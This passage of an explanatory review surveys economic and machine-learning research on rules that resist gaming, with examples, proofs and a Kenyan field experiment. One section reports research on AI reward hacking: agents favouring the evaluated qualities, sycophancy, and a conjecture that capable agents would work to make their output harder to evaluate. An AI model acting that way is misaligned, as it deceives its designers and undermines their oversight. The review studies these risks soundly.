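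Braverman and Garg suggest noise as a substitute. Suppose the exam adds a random error of up to 0.1 in either direction to every score, and the evaluator sees only the result. With a pass mark of 0.5, a candidate's chance of passing is the same as under the graded rule, so candidates gain nothing by gaming. A pass mark of 0.5 is also the best use of the noisy scores, so the evaluator has no reason to change it. Braverman and Garg argue that limiting what an evaluator sees is easier than getting it to ignore what it has seen. They also give examples where noise makes a rule more accurate overall and equally accurate for two groups with different gaming costs.

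### Declining to decide

Some evaluators can hand off a doubtful case, for example by sending a suspicious file to a human analyst. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) studies an evaluator who can pass, fail or abstain. The evaluator loses up to 1 for a mistake and c for each abstention, and agents gain only if they pass.

In the main example, honest features are spread evenly from −2 to 2, and agents above 0 are qualified. If agents can move their features by up to 1.5, a cutoff of 0 misjudges 37.5% of agents. Suppose each error adds 1 to the evaluator's loss, each abstention adds c = 0.3, and the evaluator abstains on everything between −1.5 and 1.5. Only qualified agents can now reach the 1.5 needed to pass. The evaluator misjudges nobody and leaves 37.5% of cases undecided, so its loss falls from 0.375 to 0.1125.

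But all the undecided agents in this example are unqualified. If the evaluator could move the cutoff to 1.5, it could fail them outright and have no loss. Alkarmi and colleagues hold the classifier fixed and optimise only the decision to abstain. They prove a general theorem that the best abstention policy never leaves the evaluator worse off, which follows almost at once because the evaluator may choose never to abstain. Their result is most useful to an organisation that can't change a classifier but can decide which of its outputs to act on.

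Abstention can help more when some people can't game. Suppose half the candidates in the original exam can't, and the evaluator passes scores of 0.7 and above, fails scores below 0.5 and sets the rest aside. Qualified candidates who can reach 0.7 do so, and the evaluator sets aside only the 10% of candidates who are qualified but can't game. The evaluator makes no mistakes, and this rule is better than the graded rule if setting a case aside is less than half as bad as a mistake.

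However, an evaluator who can abstain still needs to commit, because they know that everyone in the pile is qualified and would like to pass them all. If candidates expected that, the pass mark would in effect be 0.5 again, and unqualified candidates would game their way up to it.

Abstention doesn't always reduce gaming either. In Alkarmi and colleagues' example, qualified agents who would have passed honestly at a cutoff of 0 now have to inflate their features. When gaming is easy, unqualified agents may also game more in total. If agents can move by 3.5 and c is below 0.5, the share of agents who are unqualified and game falls from 50% to 37.5%, but those who still game have to move further, so the average amount of gaming by unqualified agents roughly doubles.

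### When the most accurate rule relies on gaming

The most accurate rule may allow some gaming, as Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) show in *Test Design under Falsification*. In their model, an agent who wants approval can secretly falsify what goes into a test, at a cost. The evaluator's best test sets a stricter standard than the one the evaluator cares about, so qualified agents have to falsify to meet it. The test also gives unqualified agents some chance of approval if they don't falsify, which deters them from doing so.

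The version of the exam with a qualification line at 0.9 illustrates this. Suppose a score of 1.0 always passes. Below that, the chance of passing rises from 0 at 0.8 to 0.5 at 0.9 and stays there until just short of 1.0. An unqualified candidate at 0.85 passes a quarter of the time by doing nothing, and would net no more than that by paying to reach 1.0. A qualified candidate at 0.95 passes half the time by doing nothing, but would do better by paying 0.25 to reach 1.0 and pass for certain.

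Every qualified candidate therefore passes, and the only mistake is passing the unqualified candidates who win the lottery. This rule misjudges 2.5% of candidates, compared with 5% for the lottery that stops all gaming and 10% for the best fixed mark. The gaming helps the evaluator because only qualified candidates find it worth doing.

The qualified lose 0.025 per candidate to this extra accuracy, exactly what the evaluator gains. Both lotteries have an efficiency of 0.95 by Braverman and Garg's measure, and candidates are indifferent between them. The candidate at 0.95, for example, nets 0.75 either way, by giving up 0.25 for a certain pass under one rule or by passing three times in four under the other.

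Agents are sometimes better off under a gaming-resistant test. In an earlier version of *Test Design under Falsification*, the evaluator's best test can impose large falsification costs on agents, and they do strictly better under the best test that is immune to falsification. An evaluator who chooses tests only for accuracy has no reason to consider this benefit to agents.

The conclusion also depends on how falsification affects the meaning of a grade. Another early version, by Perez and Skreta, covers a setting where falsification can earn better grades but also devalues them. In that setting, the evaluator loses nothing by choosing a falsification-proof test. The best such test has a single failing grade and a range of passing grades. Good agents never fail it, though bad ones may pass, and it gives the evaluator at least half the value of knowing the truth.

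Agents have more room to game when they take several tests in turn. *Testing under Strategic Manipulation* (Qiu and Shan, 2026) describes European banks that report one safety ratio every quarter and another every month. Some banks cut their liquid assets just before the quarter ended to improve the quarterly ratio, then built them up again. A bank that does this can meet each requirement on its reporting date without ever meeting both at once.

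In Qiu and Shan's model, an evaluator wants to pass as many qualified agents as possible without passing any unqualified ones. If everyone faces the same procedure, the best choice is a pair of tests stricter than the real criteria, given in a fixed order that agents know. The evaluator can do better by letting each agent choose between two procedures. Qiu and Shan construct a pair that each keep out all the unqualified agents and together admit all the qualified ones, so the evaluator loses no accuracy. But agents who only just qualify still have to spend resources to pass tests stricter than the criteria they already meet, and the evaluator's objective doesn't count that spending.

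### What qualified people pay

In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define the social burden of a rule as the average cost that qualified people would have to incur to be accepted, whether or not they actually incur it. They prove that if moving to a more promising profile always costs something and moving to a less promising one costs nothing, an evaluator can only be more accurate than the naive rule by increasing this burden. The most accurate committed rule imposes the largest burden of any rule worth considering.

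In the exam, the burden is 0 at a mark of 0.5, 0.05 at 0.6 and 0.20 at 0.7. Accuracy rises by ten percentage points at each step, but the second step adds three times as much burden as the first. An evaluator who gives some weight to the burden on candidates might therefore stop short of 0.7. Milli and colleagues give the example of an aid organisation after a natural disaster. Making the people who qualify prove it is especially harmful because they are in need, but giving aid to others is also a serious loss when supplies are short.

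They also find that the most accurate committed rule is one of a range of fixed points in their model, and that all the others impose less burden. The exam follows the same pattern, with every mark from 0.6 to 0.7 being a fixed point. At a mark of 0.6, half of the candidates who game their way up to the mark are qualified, so the evaluator has no reason to turn them away. If an evaluator started at 0.5 and kept raising the mark in small steps as long as most of the candidates scoring exactly at the mark were unqualified, it would stop at 0.6. That mark would misjudge 10% of candidates and impose a quarter of the burden of the 0.7 mark.

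Braverman and Garg object that social burden counts costs nobody incurs. A qualified person whose features look very poor would fail even if nobody gamed the rule. Social burden still counts the large cost this person would have to incur to pass, although the fault may lie in how poorly the features capture qualification. Braverman and Garg's own measure counts only the costs that qualified people actually incur. Milli and colleagues defend social burden because it doesn't assume that people respond optimally, which they doubt.

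One group can bear more of the burden even if gaming costs everyone the same, because its members start with lower scores. Milli and colleagues studied 301,536 American credit scores, rescaled to 0–100, and records of who later fell at least 90 days behind on a debt. Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. If each point costs the same to gain, raising the lender's cutoff by a point adds the same cost for every borrower below it. A larger share of creditworthy black borrowers than of creditworthy white borrowers is below the cutoff, so the gap in burden widens as the cutoff rises.

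Milli and colleagues took the difference in scores from data but assumed the cost per point. They calculated the gap for a range of such costs, and it grew with the cutoff every time. They did not observe how much borrowers spend on improving their scores, so the study is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

If gaming costs one group κ times as much as an otherwise identical group, its burden is also κ times as large. Suppose that raising a score by d costs half the exam's candidates 10d and the other half 5d. At a mark of 0.7, the burden is 0.40 for the group with the higher cost and 0.20 for the other. Qualified candidates in the higher-cost group with scores below 0.6 don't raise their scores and therefore fail, because reaching 0.7 would cost them more than a pass is worth.

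*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) models an evaluator that must use one rule for two groups, one of which can game it more easily, as richer students can with test preparation. The paper proves that, however the evaluator weighs wrongful passes against wrongful failures, its best rule wrongly passes only members of the group that can game it more easily and wrongly fails only members of the other.

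How the evaluator divides the errors may depend on details that have nothing to do with fairness. Hu and colleagues consider two groups of equal size with evenly spread features and proportional costs. If each further point of gaming costs less than the last, the most accurate mark makes no errors on the high-cost group. If each further point costs more, the most accurate mark makes no errors on the low-cost group, and all the errors fall on qualified members of the high-cost group. If the cost per point is constant, the two marks are equally accurate. The exam where half the candidates can't game is an extreme version of this last case. A mark of 0.5 wrongly passes 10% of candidates and a mark of 0.7 wrongly fails 10%, so they are equally accurate.

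Higher gaming costs put people at a disadvantage only when they share a rule with people who can game more cheaply. Braverman and Garg show that with a separate rule for each group, an evaluator could judge the high-cost group at least as efficiently as the other. In the exam, a lottery for people who pay 10d can be twice as steep without giving them a reason to game, and it misjudges only 2.5% of them. Separate rules may not be possible, though, because evaluators often can't identify the groups or may not be legally allowed to treat them differently.

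Helping the group with higher gaming costs pay them can hurt both groups, as an example from Hu and colleagues shows. Features in the example run from 0 to 1. Members of group A are qualified from 0.4, and members of group B, who face higher gaming costs, are qualified from 0.3. Without a subsidy, the evaluator's best passing mark is 0.398. With that mark, the evaluator judges everyone in B correctly but wrongly passes members of A whose honest features are between 0.272 and 0.4.

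Suppose the evaluator can pay part of B's gaming costs. Its best choice is to pay about 44% of them and raise the mark to 0.546. The higher mark removes the errors on A, but qualified members of B between 0.3 and 0.348 now fail. The B members who still pass also pay more than before, because the subsidy doesn't cover the added cost of reaching the higher mark. For example, someone in B at 0.35 used to pay 0.47 to pass and now pays 0.99. Members of A lose too, since they face the higher mark without a subsidy. Nobody in either group is better off, but the share of people the evaluator misjudges falls from 6.4% to 2.4%.

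This example is constructed, and Hu and colleagues don't estimate how often real subsidies would backfire. They point out that an evaluator can avoid the problem by classifying people as it did before the subsidy. Here, keeping the mark at 0.398 would help B but also let in unqualified members of B from about 0.23 upwards. The evaluator would misjudge 9.8% of people and also pay for the subsidy.

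## Can a committed rule turn gaming into real effort?

In the examples so far, any effort an agent puts into raising its score is wasted. But students can raise their marks by studying as well as by cheating, so a teacher who wants them to learn needs a rule that discourages cheating and encourages studying. Ignoring every mark would end the cheating but also remove the reason to study.

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) models an evaluator who wants a particular kind of effort but can see only its results. The agent has a fixed amount of effort to divide among several actions, such as studying and cheating. Each action adds known amounts to one or more features, such as an exam mark and a homework mark. The evaluator announces a rule for turning the features into a score, and the agent divides its effort to get the highest score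 it can.

### Making study worth more than cheating

Suppose one unit of study adds 2 to the exam mark and 2 to the homework mark, while one unit of cheating adds 3 to the homework mark only. The teacher weights the exam by a and homework by h, where a + h = 1. A unit of study then adds 2a + 2h to the final grade, and a unit of cheating adds 3h. Studying raises the grade at least as much as cheating only if h is at most 2a, so homework can count for at most twice as much as the exam.

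That limit may conflict with predicting knowledge accurately. Suppose that in past classes, where nobody could cheat, each mark equalled the student's knowledge plus a random error. The error had a variance of 4 for the exam, which is a single sitting, and 1 for homework. The weights that best predict knowledge are then 0.2 for the exam and 0.8 for homework.

| Exam weight | Homework weight | Grade from a unit of study | Grade from a unit of cheating | Student's choice | Average squared error on honest marks |
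|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 2 | 2.4 | Cheat | 0.80 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 2 | 2.0 | Either | 0.89 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.5 | Study | 1.25 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 2 | 1.2 | Study | 1.60 |

The teacher should therefore use weights of about one third and two thirds, with slightly more on the exam to break the tie. This raises the prediction error by about 11%, but students then put all their effort into studying.

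Unlike in Frankel and Kartik's model, the committed rule can be less accurate here than the fixed point. If all the students have the same budget and cheat equally well, the teacher can subtract the inflation and keep the weights at 0.2 and 0.8. This is a fixed point with an error of only 0.80. The students learn nothing, but a teacher who cared only about accuracy would have no reason to change the weights.

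The better rule also works only if the teacher commits to it. Once the students have studied, their marks reflect what they know, and the teacher would predict their knowledge best by going back to 0.2 and 0.8. Students who expect this switch will cheat from the start.

### Which kinds of effort a rule can induce

Kleinberg and Raghavan's general condition depends on whether the agent could replace the effort the evaluator wants with a smaller amount of other effort. They define an action's substitutability, κ, as the smallest amount of effort, spread over any actions, that raises every feature by at least as much as one unit of that action does. This amount can't exceed 1, because the agent can always use the action itself. If κ is below 1, the agent can do at least as well on every feature with less effort, so it never chooses the action. If κ equals 1, some set of weights makes the action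 a best response.

In the homework example κ is 1, because only study raises the exam mark. Kleinberg and Raghavan's own example is less favourable to the teacher, since students can also cheat on the exam. If each kind of cheating adds 3 to its own mark, replacing a unit of study takes two thirds of a unit of each kind, or 1.33 units in total. Raising both marks together then takes less effort by studying, although raising either one alone takes less effort by cheating. Any weights between one third and two thirds will lead students to study. If each kind of cheating adds 5, replacing a unit of study takes only 0.8 units in total, and no weights will lead them to study.

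A more elaborate rule wouldn't help. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any monotone rule can induce some division of effort, a linear rule can too. A monotone rule is one where better marks never lower the score and there is always some mark worth raising. The proof shows that when no other mix of actions can produce the same marks with less effort, a linear rule can weight the marks so that no action earns more per unit of effort than the desired ones. If marks rise more slowly as effort increases, the weights need to change, but suitable weights exist in the same cases.

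An evaluator may be able to induce either of two good kinds of effort but not both together. Suppose that in an hour, practising essays adds 3 to an essay mark, practising problems adds 3 to a problem mark, and learning test tricks adds 2 to both. A teacher can get students to practise essays by grading mostly essays, or problems by grading mostly problems. But half an hour of each adds 1.5 to each mark, and 45 minutes of test tricks does the same, so no monotone rule gets students to practise both. With many actions, finding the best achievable combination is NP-hard. Fitting weights to past data while ruling out unwanted effort is also NP-hard in general, but it is manageable when the evaluator wants just one kind of effort, as in the homework example.

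The model covers one agent, or a group of identical agents, whose options the evaluator knows. Differences between agents can make predictions much less accurate. If some students in the homework example gain 5 from a unit of cheating instead of 3, the teacher has to cut the homework weight to 0.4 to make them study. The prediction error for the whole class is then 1.60, twice the minimum.

Kleinberg and Raghavan also leave open what happens when the evaluator can only pass or fail people. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies that case, where agents invest enough effort to pass with reasonably high probability. It also covers agents who don't fully know the rule or how their actions affect their features.

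### Knowing what causes quality

The teacher in the homework example could choose the weights because the example specified the effects of studying and cheating. Real evaluators usually have only records of people's features and outcomes. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, argue that such records aren't enough.

They consider a software company that looks at job applicants' contributions to open-source projects. Better engineers contribute more. This may be because contributing makes people better engineers, or because people who are already good like to contribute. Either explanation can fit the same records. If the company rewards contributions, applicants will contribute more in both cases, but their skill will improve only in the first.

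Miller and colleagues therefore define the improvement a rule causes as the average quality of people after they respond to it, minus their average quality before. They classify a rule as incentivising improvement if this difference is positive, and as incentivising gaming otherwise.

An evaluator can still use features that don't cause quality. In the homework example, neither mark causes knowledge, but the right weights on them lead students to put all their effort into studying. Miller and colleagues give an example in which the rule scores a single feature that is purely a result of quality. People still raise their quality if changing the feature together with its cause is easier than faking the feature alone. The evaluator has to know both what causes quality and how hard each change is for people.

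Their main theorem shows that this takes enough causal knowledge to work out the direction of causation throughout the system. It concerns a procedure that, for any population and any costs, either finds a rule that raises quality or correctly reports that none exists. Such a procedure could determine which of two linked variables, A and B, causes the other. If B is treated as the quality and A is the only thing people can change, the procedure finds a rule exactly when A causes B. Repeating this test for each link would settle every direction, which in general nobody can do from observational data alone. The theorem assumes that changing a cause can always improve its effect.

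A teacher with one class doesn't need a procedure that works for every population. Common sense or a small experiment might supply the one causal fact that matters, and Miller and colleagues say their result is not a hardness result. But plausible guesses can be wrong. Miller and colleagues mention evidence, for example, that rewarding employees for punctuality doesn't make them more productive.

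The same difficulty affects some results on deterring gaming. Milli and colleagues, and Braverman and Garg, assume a cost function that is positive only for changes that make people more qualified or more likely to be qualified. Miller and colleagues prove that constructing such a cost function from data would also reveal the direction of causation.

### Pass marks and improvement

*Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2020) studies an evaluator who only wants to raise the average quality of the population. Quality is a weighted sum of many features, some of which the evaluator sees. People in this model really change their features, at a cost proportional to the size of the change, so there is no gaming.

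If the evaluator uses a linear scoring rule, the one that most improves quality weights each visible feature in proportion to how much that feature contributes to quality. Unlike the weights in a predictive rule, these weights don't depend on what the population looks like. For example, a car insurer's predictive rule might give a lot of weight to age because age correlates with driving habits that the insurer can't see. If age itself makes nobody safer, the rule that most improves driving gives it no weight.

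A pass mark, by contrast, motivates only people who are below it and close enough to reach it. Haghtalab and colleagues give an example where quality depends equally on three features and the evaluator sees only two. Everyone starts at 0 on the first visible feature, and people are spread evenly over a wide range on the second. If that range is −10 to 10 and people are willing to move by at most 1, a pass mark of 1 on the first feature makes everybody improve by 1. A pass mark on the sum of the two features motivates only about 7% of people, who move half as far on average, and it produces at most a twentieth of the improvement.

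However, everybody passes under the better rule, so the result no longer helps the evaluator choose between people. An evaluator who has to select the best candidates as well as motivate them would need another test.

*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models agents who face a pass mark and can game, improve or do nothing. Both gaming and improving raise the score by an uncertain amount. Improving is harder than gaming, but it tends to raise the score more and always makes the agent qualified.

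Suppose passing is worth 1. Gaming costs 0.2 and adds anything from 0 to 0.4 to the score with equal probability, while improving costs 0.3 and adds anything from 0.4 to 0.8. Agents more than 0.68 below the passing mark do nothing, because even improving is too unlikely to get them a pass. Those between 0.04 and 0.68 below it improve, and those less than 0.04 below it game, because gaming costs less and will almost certainly succeed.

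If the evaluator raises the mark from 0.5 to 0.6, an unqualified agent at 0.48 switches from gaming to improving. At the lower mark, gaming has a 95% chance of success and a net payoff of 0.75, compared with 0.70 for improving. Raising the mark cuts gaming's chance of success to 70% and its net payoff to 0.50, while the payoff from improving stays at 0.70.

Alhanouti and Naghizadeh prove a version of this for whole populations. Under their conditions, a firm that anticipates strategic behaviour sets a higher pass mark than one that doesn't. Unqualified people then game less, and both groups improve more if improving doesn't take too much effort. Qualified people also game more, which doesn't hurt the firm because it wants to accept them. This extra gaming is the burden on qualified people that Milli and colleagues described.

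The proof requires several conditions on how scores are distributed, partly because a higher mark can be out of reach for some people. The mark determines which people face each choice, but it doesn't change how the options compare in difficulty and effectiveness. If improving is hard enough, everyone who responds will game, whatever the mark.

Alhanouti and Naghizadeh also ran simulations using real distributions of American credit scores. They simulated people's responses, with costs and effects loosely based on reports about credit repair. The firm that anticipated these responses got more improvement from unqualified people, and usually less gaming. Gaming rose slightly when less than about a quarter of the group was initially qualified.

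They then required the firm to accept people from two groups at equal rates, or to accept equal shares of the qualified people in each. To comply, the firm lowered the mark for the disadvantaged group. If it ignored strategic behaviour, fewer people in that group improved than without the requirement, because more of them could get in by gaming. If it anticipated this behaviour, it lowered the mark less and kept more of the incentive to improve. In these simulations, both groups can game and improve equally easily, so the results don't cover the unequal difficulty that Hu and colleagues studied.

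### When part of the quality goes unmeasured

Every rule so far relies on the desired effort showing up in what the evaluator sees. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines jobs where some of that effort doesn't show up. Its best-known example is paying teachers according to test scores. Tests can measure basic skills, but teachers should also encourage curiosity and creative thinking, which tests measure poorly. A bonus for test scores makes teachers work harder but also draws their attention away from the rest of the job.

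Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best bonus may be zero. They consider a building contractor who divides attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and care, which the homeowner can't. The job is worthless without care. The contractor doesn't mind some work, so for a flat fee will put in a certain amount of attention and divide it as the homeowner asks.

Suppose that amount is 10 hours and the value of the job is the square root of the product of care hours and speed hours. With a flat fee and an even split, the job is worth 5. If the homeowner adds any bonus for speed, however small, the contractor gains by moving every hour to speed. The contractor may then work 12 hours instead of 10, but the job is worth nothing because none of those hours go to care.

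This result depends on two assumptions. The contractor has to be willing to do some work without a bonus, since otherwise a flat fee would buy nothing. And an hour on one task has to be a perfect substitute for an hour on the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a formula for less extreme cases. If the agent's measured work has no random error, the best bonus for it is

α = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more measured work, and B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work. C₁₂ is how much an extra unit of measured work raises the marginal cost of unmeasured work, and C₂₂ is how much an extra unit of unmeasured work raises it. When B₁ and B₂ are both 1, the best bonus is 1 if the tasks don't interact, 0.5 if they compete and C₁₂ is half of C₂₂, and 1.5 if each makes the other easier and C₁₂ is minus half of C₂₂. A teacher whose drills in basic skills also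 make creative work easier to teach should therefore get a larger bonus for test scores, even though nobody measures the creative work.

In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) applies the same reasoning to manipulation. Suppose an employer sees only the sum of real work and manipulation, and values only the work. If each costs the agent half its square, a bonus of α per unit produces α of each. The net value is the work minus both costs, or α − α², which is highest when the bonus is 0.5. A bonus of 1 would be best if the agent couldn't manipulate, but here it produces a net value of zero, because the cost of the manipulation cancels the net gain from the work.

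That bonus halves both the manipulation and the real work. With a single measure, the employer can change how strongly it rewards the agent but not what it rewards. The teacher in the homework example had two marks and could shift weight between them until study became the better choice.

Holmström's example is the American bank Wells Fargo, which set demanding sales targets and measured its branch managers against them daily. Some managers opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties. In such cases, he recommends weak incentives along with other ways of directing effort. An employer can restrict what people do at work, or give the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another. With the tasks divided, a strong bonus for the first doesn't pull anyone away from the unmeasured tasks.

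### How inevitable is reward hacking?

Wang and Huang (2026) apply the multitask model to AI in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the designers wanted. Wang and Huang argue that optimising any agent against an evaluation that covers only part of what its designers care about leads to reward hacking, so developers can't fix it one case at a time.

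In their model, an AI system's work has N qualities, such as accuracy and honesty, and the evaluation covers K of them, with K less than N. The agent has a fixed budget of effort, and each unit goes towards one quality, with diminishing returns. The designer gives quality i a weight of wᵢ. The agent behaves as if its own weight were

- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers the quality
- (1 − λ)wᵢ if it doesn't

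Here rᵢ is the weight the evaluation gives to the quality. The agent has partly absorbed the designer's goals, and λ measures, from 0 to 1, how much it is driven by the score rather than by those goals. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing how a system behaves with and without evaluation.

Their distortion index, Dᵢ, is the agent's weight on quality i divided by the designer's. It equals 1 − λ for every uncovered quality and is higher for every covered one, so the agent's priorities can't be in the same proportions as the designer's. If both the agent and the designer would put some effort into every quality, the agent puts too little into the uncovered ones, and its work is worth less than it could be.

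Suppose two qualities matter equally, the evaluation covers only the first, and each equals the square root of the effort spent on it. With λ = 0.5 and r = 1, the agent's weights are 1 and 0.5. It puts 80% of its effort into the covered quality instead of 50%, and total value falls by about 5%. With λ = 0.9, it puts 99% there and total value falls by 23%.

The proof is correct, but it assumes much of its conclusion. It needs at least one quality to have no effect on the score. This is a stronger assumption than the axiom that an evaluation has fewer dimensions than quality does, which Wang and Huang include among the axioms they say no alignment researcher should deny. That axiom alone doesn't produce distortion, because a single-number score can still reflect every quality. If the score weighted the qualities as the designer does, an agent that maximised it would divide its effort perfectly.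 The stronger assumption is plausible for most real evaluations, but it doesn't follow from their being finite.

The proof also assumes that effort on one quality doesn't improve the others. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's terms, effort on an uncovered quality then has a substitutability of 0, because the agent can drop it without losing any marks. But in the homework example, the teacher never measures knowledge directly, and students still put all their effort into studying. Wang and Huang accept that the distortion shrinks if the same effort improves both covered and uncovered qualities, but they say it persists as long as some uncovered quality is imperfectly correlated with all the covered ones.

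Even where distortion is inevitable, it may be small. In the two-quality example with λ = 0.5, when r is cut from 1 to 0.1, the agent puts 55% of its effort into the covered quality and the loss is only about 0.1%. If r were zero, there would be no loss. This again supports weak incentives, which have no downside in this example because the agent always uses its full budget and, without a score, already divides its effort to match the designer's priorities. The example leaves out a main purpose of scoring a model in training, which is to make it better at the task.

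Wang and Huang also want to use the index to predict which qualities a system will neglect or overdo. Developers can often calculate how strongly a reward model responds to each quality, which employers can rarely do with human judgement. One of Wang and Huang's examples is sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear. If the people rating answers can't easily tell a pleasing wrong answer from an uncomfortable right one, the reward will put too much weight on pleasing the user.

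But a covered quality with an index above 1 can still get less effort than it should, contrary to Wang and Huang's claim, because its share of effort depends on how its index compares with the others. Suppose three qualities are equally important, with λ = 0.5, the same square-root returns, and evaluation weights of 10, 1.2 and 0. The second quality has an index of 1.1, but its share of effort falls from 33% to about 4% because the first, with an index of 5.5, takes nearly all of it.

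*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, includes a check based on this work. Developers list the qualities they care about and label each test with the qualities it covers. The library then gives each quality a distortion score of 1 minus the ratio of its coverage to that of the best-covered quality. If no test covers honesty, honesty scores 1. The score is useful for spotting gaps, but its formula differs from Wang and Huang's and omits λ and the designer's weights. A low score therefore means that a quality is well tested compared with the others, not that the agent will give it the right amount of effort.

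A second theorem concerns AI agents that use tools. Wang and Huang assume that each tool adds a quality to check, and that a fixed fraction of the pairs of tools add another, such as whether the output of one is a suitable input for the other. If every pair adds one, 4 tools produce 10 qualities and 100 tools produce 5,050. An evaluator who can cover two qualities per tool covers 80% of the qualities with 4 tools and 4% with 100. As tools are added, the share covered tends to zero whenever the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. But this share counts every quality equally. If the qualities added by most pairs hardly matter to the designer, an evaluation could miss most of the qualities and still cover most of the value.

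Wang and Huang add two conjectures, which they label as unproved. The first is that above some level of capability, an agent would start spending effort on making its work harder to evaluate, instead of only shifting effort towards what the evaluation covers. The second is that past that level, a more capable agent might produce worse results for its designer. Their partial argument is that extra work brings diminishing returns while the gain from weakening the evaluation keeps growing, so weakening the evaluation should eventually bring the larger gain. They have not shown that this holds in general, and they say that testing it would require sufficiently capable systems.

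## Have such rules worked on real people, and must they be public?

Most of the results so far are proofs, worked examples or simulations. Hardt and colleagues used real spam reviews in their test but simulated the gaming. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) report what they believe is the first field experiment to use gaming-resistant rules on people who could really game them.

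The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Many lenders in Kenya decide on small loans by scoring how applicants use their phones, and about 27% of adults had such a loan at the time. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that recorded phone use and paid people according to the traits it predicted. One message offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app predicted that the user was a high earner. Others offered rewards for using a phone like someone intelligent or skilled with technology. The researchers had recorded each trait at the start, so people could raise their payment by changing how they used their phones, but this didn't change the recorded trait.

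### Measuring what each behaviour costs to change

To anticipate gaming, the researchers needed to know how easily people could change each behaviour. In some weeks they paid participants a flat amount, whatever they did. In others they paid for one behaviour at a randomly chosen rate, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call. They then estimated, for each behaviour:

change in behaviour = γβ/c

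Here β is the payment per action in cents, c is the difficulty of changing that behaviour, and γ is the person's gaming ability. This model has the same form as Frankel and Kartik's, with 1/c in place of their m, except that each behaviour has its own c.

The estimate of c was 0.035 for sending a text, 0.48 for making a call and 1.11 for receiving one. If γ is 1, paying one cent per action therefore leads to about 29 extra texts, two extra calls made or one extra call received. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as people at the 10th. Those who rated their own technical skills as advanced had an advantage of only 9%, so most of the variation came from differences that the researchers couldn't observe.

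The formula fitted reasonably well. Behaviour changed roughly in proportion to the payment, although people responded less to penalties than to rewards. The researchers left out effects of one behaviour on another because they could rarely measure these effects precisely. Some probably exist, since paying people for missed incoming calls also led them to send more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring them.

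### From costs to a rule

The naive rule came from LASSO, a form of linear regression that drops weak predictors, fitted to weeks when nobody had a reason to game. For the gaming-aware rule, the researchers chose the constant α and the weights β to minimise the average of

[y − α − Σ βₖ(xₖ + γβₖ/cₖ)]²

where y is the payment they would have made if they knew the person's trait and xₖ is the person's natural level of behaviour k. The term γβₖ/cₖ adds the gaming that the weights themselves would cause. They averaged over the estimated spread of γ, because a real evaluator wouldn't know each person's ability. They also limited both rules to three behaviours, partly so that participants could read them on a small screen.

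The naive rule for income added 0.63 cents per call made, subtracted 0.40 cents per text sent and added 0.07 cents per text received. The gaming-aware rule still added 0.54 cents per call made, but subtracted only 0.11 cents per text sent. It had no general term for texts received, but subtracted 0.12 cents for each text sent or received in the evening.

The estimated costs explain the change. With γ equal to 1, a participant could raise their payment by 5.4 cents under the naive rule, including 4.5 cents from sending fewer texts, but by only 1.2 cents under the gaming-aware rule. These gains are proportional to γ, so the gaming-aware rule shrinks the differences between good and bad gamers by the same factor.

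### What happened when people saw the rule

The final stage ran for eight weeks in late 2019 and early 2020. Each week, the researchers randomly chose which trait a participant would be paid for appearing to have, which kind of rule would decide the payment, and whether the participant could see the rule. Those who could see it got the formula in plain language and a calculator with sliders that showed what different behaviour would earn. The others knew only the trait and the maximum payment.

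The table shows the root mean squared error, which measures how far payments were from what the researchers wanted to pay. Errors are pooled across all traits, with standard errors in brackets.

| Situation | Naive rule | Gaming-aware rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ungamed data | $3.66 (0.02) | $3.74 (0.02) |
| Rule in use but hidden | $3.78 (0.08) | $3.71 (0.07) |
| Rule in use and disclosed | $4.64 (0.17) | $4.13 (0.13) |
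| Model's prediction for disclosure | $7.78 (0.21) | $4.02 (0.02) |

On ungamed data, the gaming-aware rule was 8 cents, or about 2%, less accurate than the naive rule. Once people could see the rules, it was 51 cents, or 11%, more accurate, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.021). For income alone it was 5% more accurate, but each disclosed rule had fewer than 100 weekly observations, so that difference could easily be chance.

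Björkegren and colleagues estimate that disclosing the naive rule raised its error by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points). When the evaluator also switched to the gaming-aware rule, error rose by only 9.3% (standard error 4.2 points). Both increases are relative to the hidden naive rule. The gaming-aware rule performed 11% worse when disclosed than when hidden.

These estimates have changed as the researchers revised their analysis. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reported 23% and about 8%, and *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023) reported 17% and 6%. The gaming-aware rule does better in all three versions, but the standard errors are too large to put much weight on the exact percentages.

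The model greatly overestimated the harm to the naive rule. It predicted that the gaming-aware rule would be $3.76 more accurate after disclosure, about seven times the observed gap. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) suggest in their online appendix that the method works by avoiding rules that are easy to game, and may not need precise measurements of how hard gaming is.

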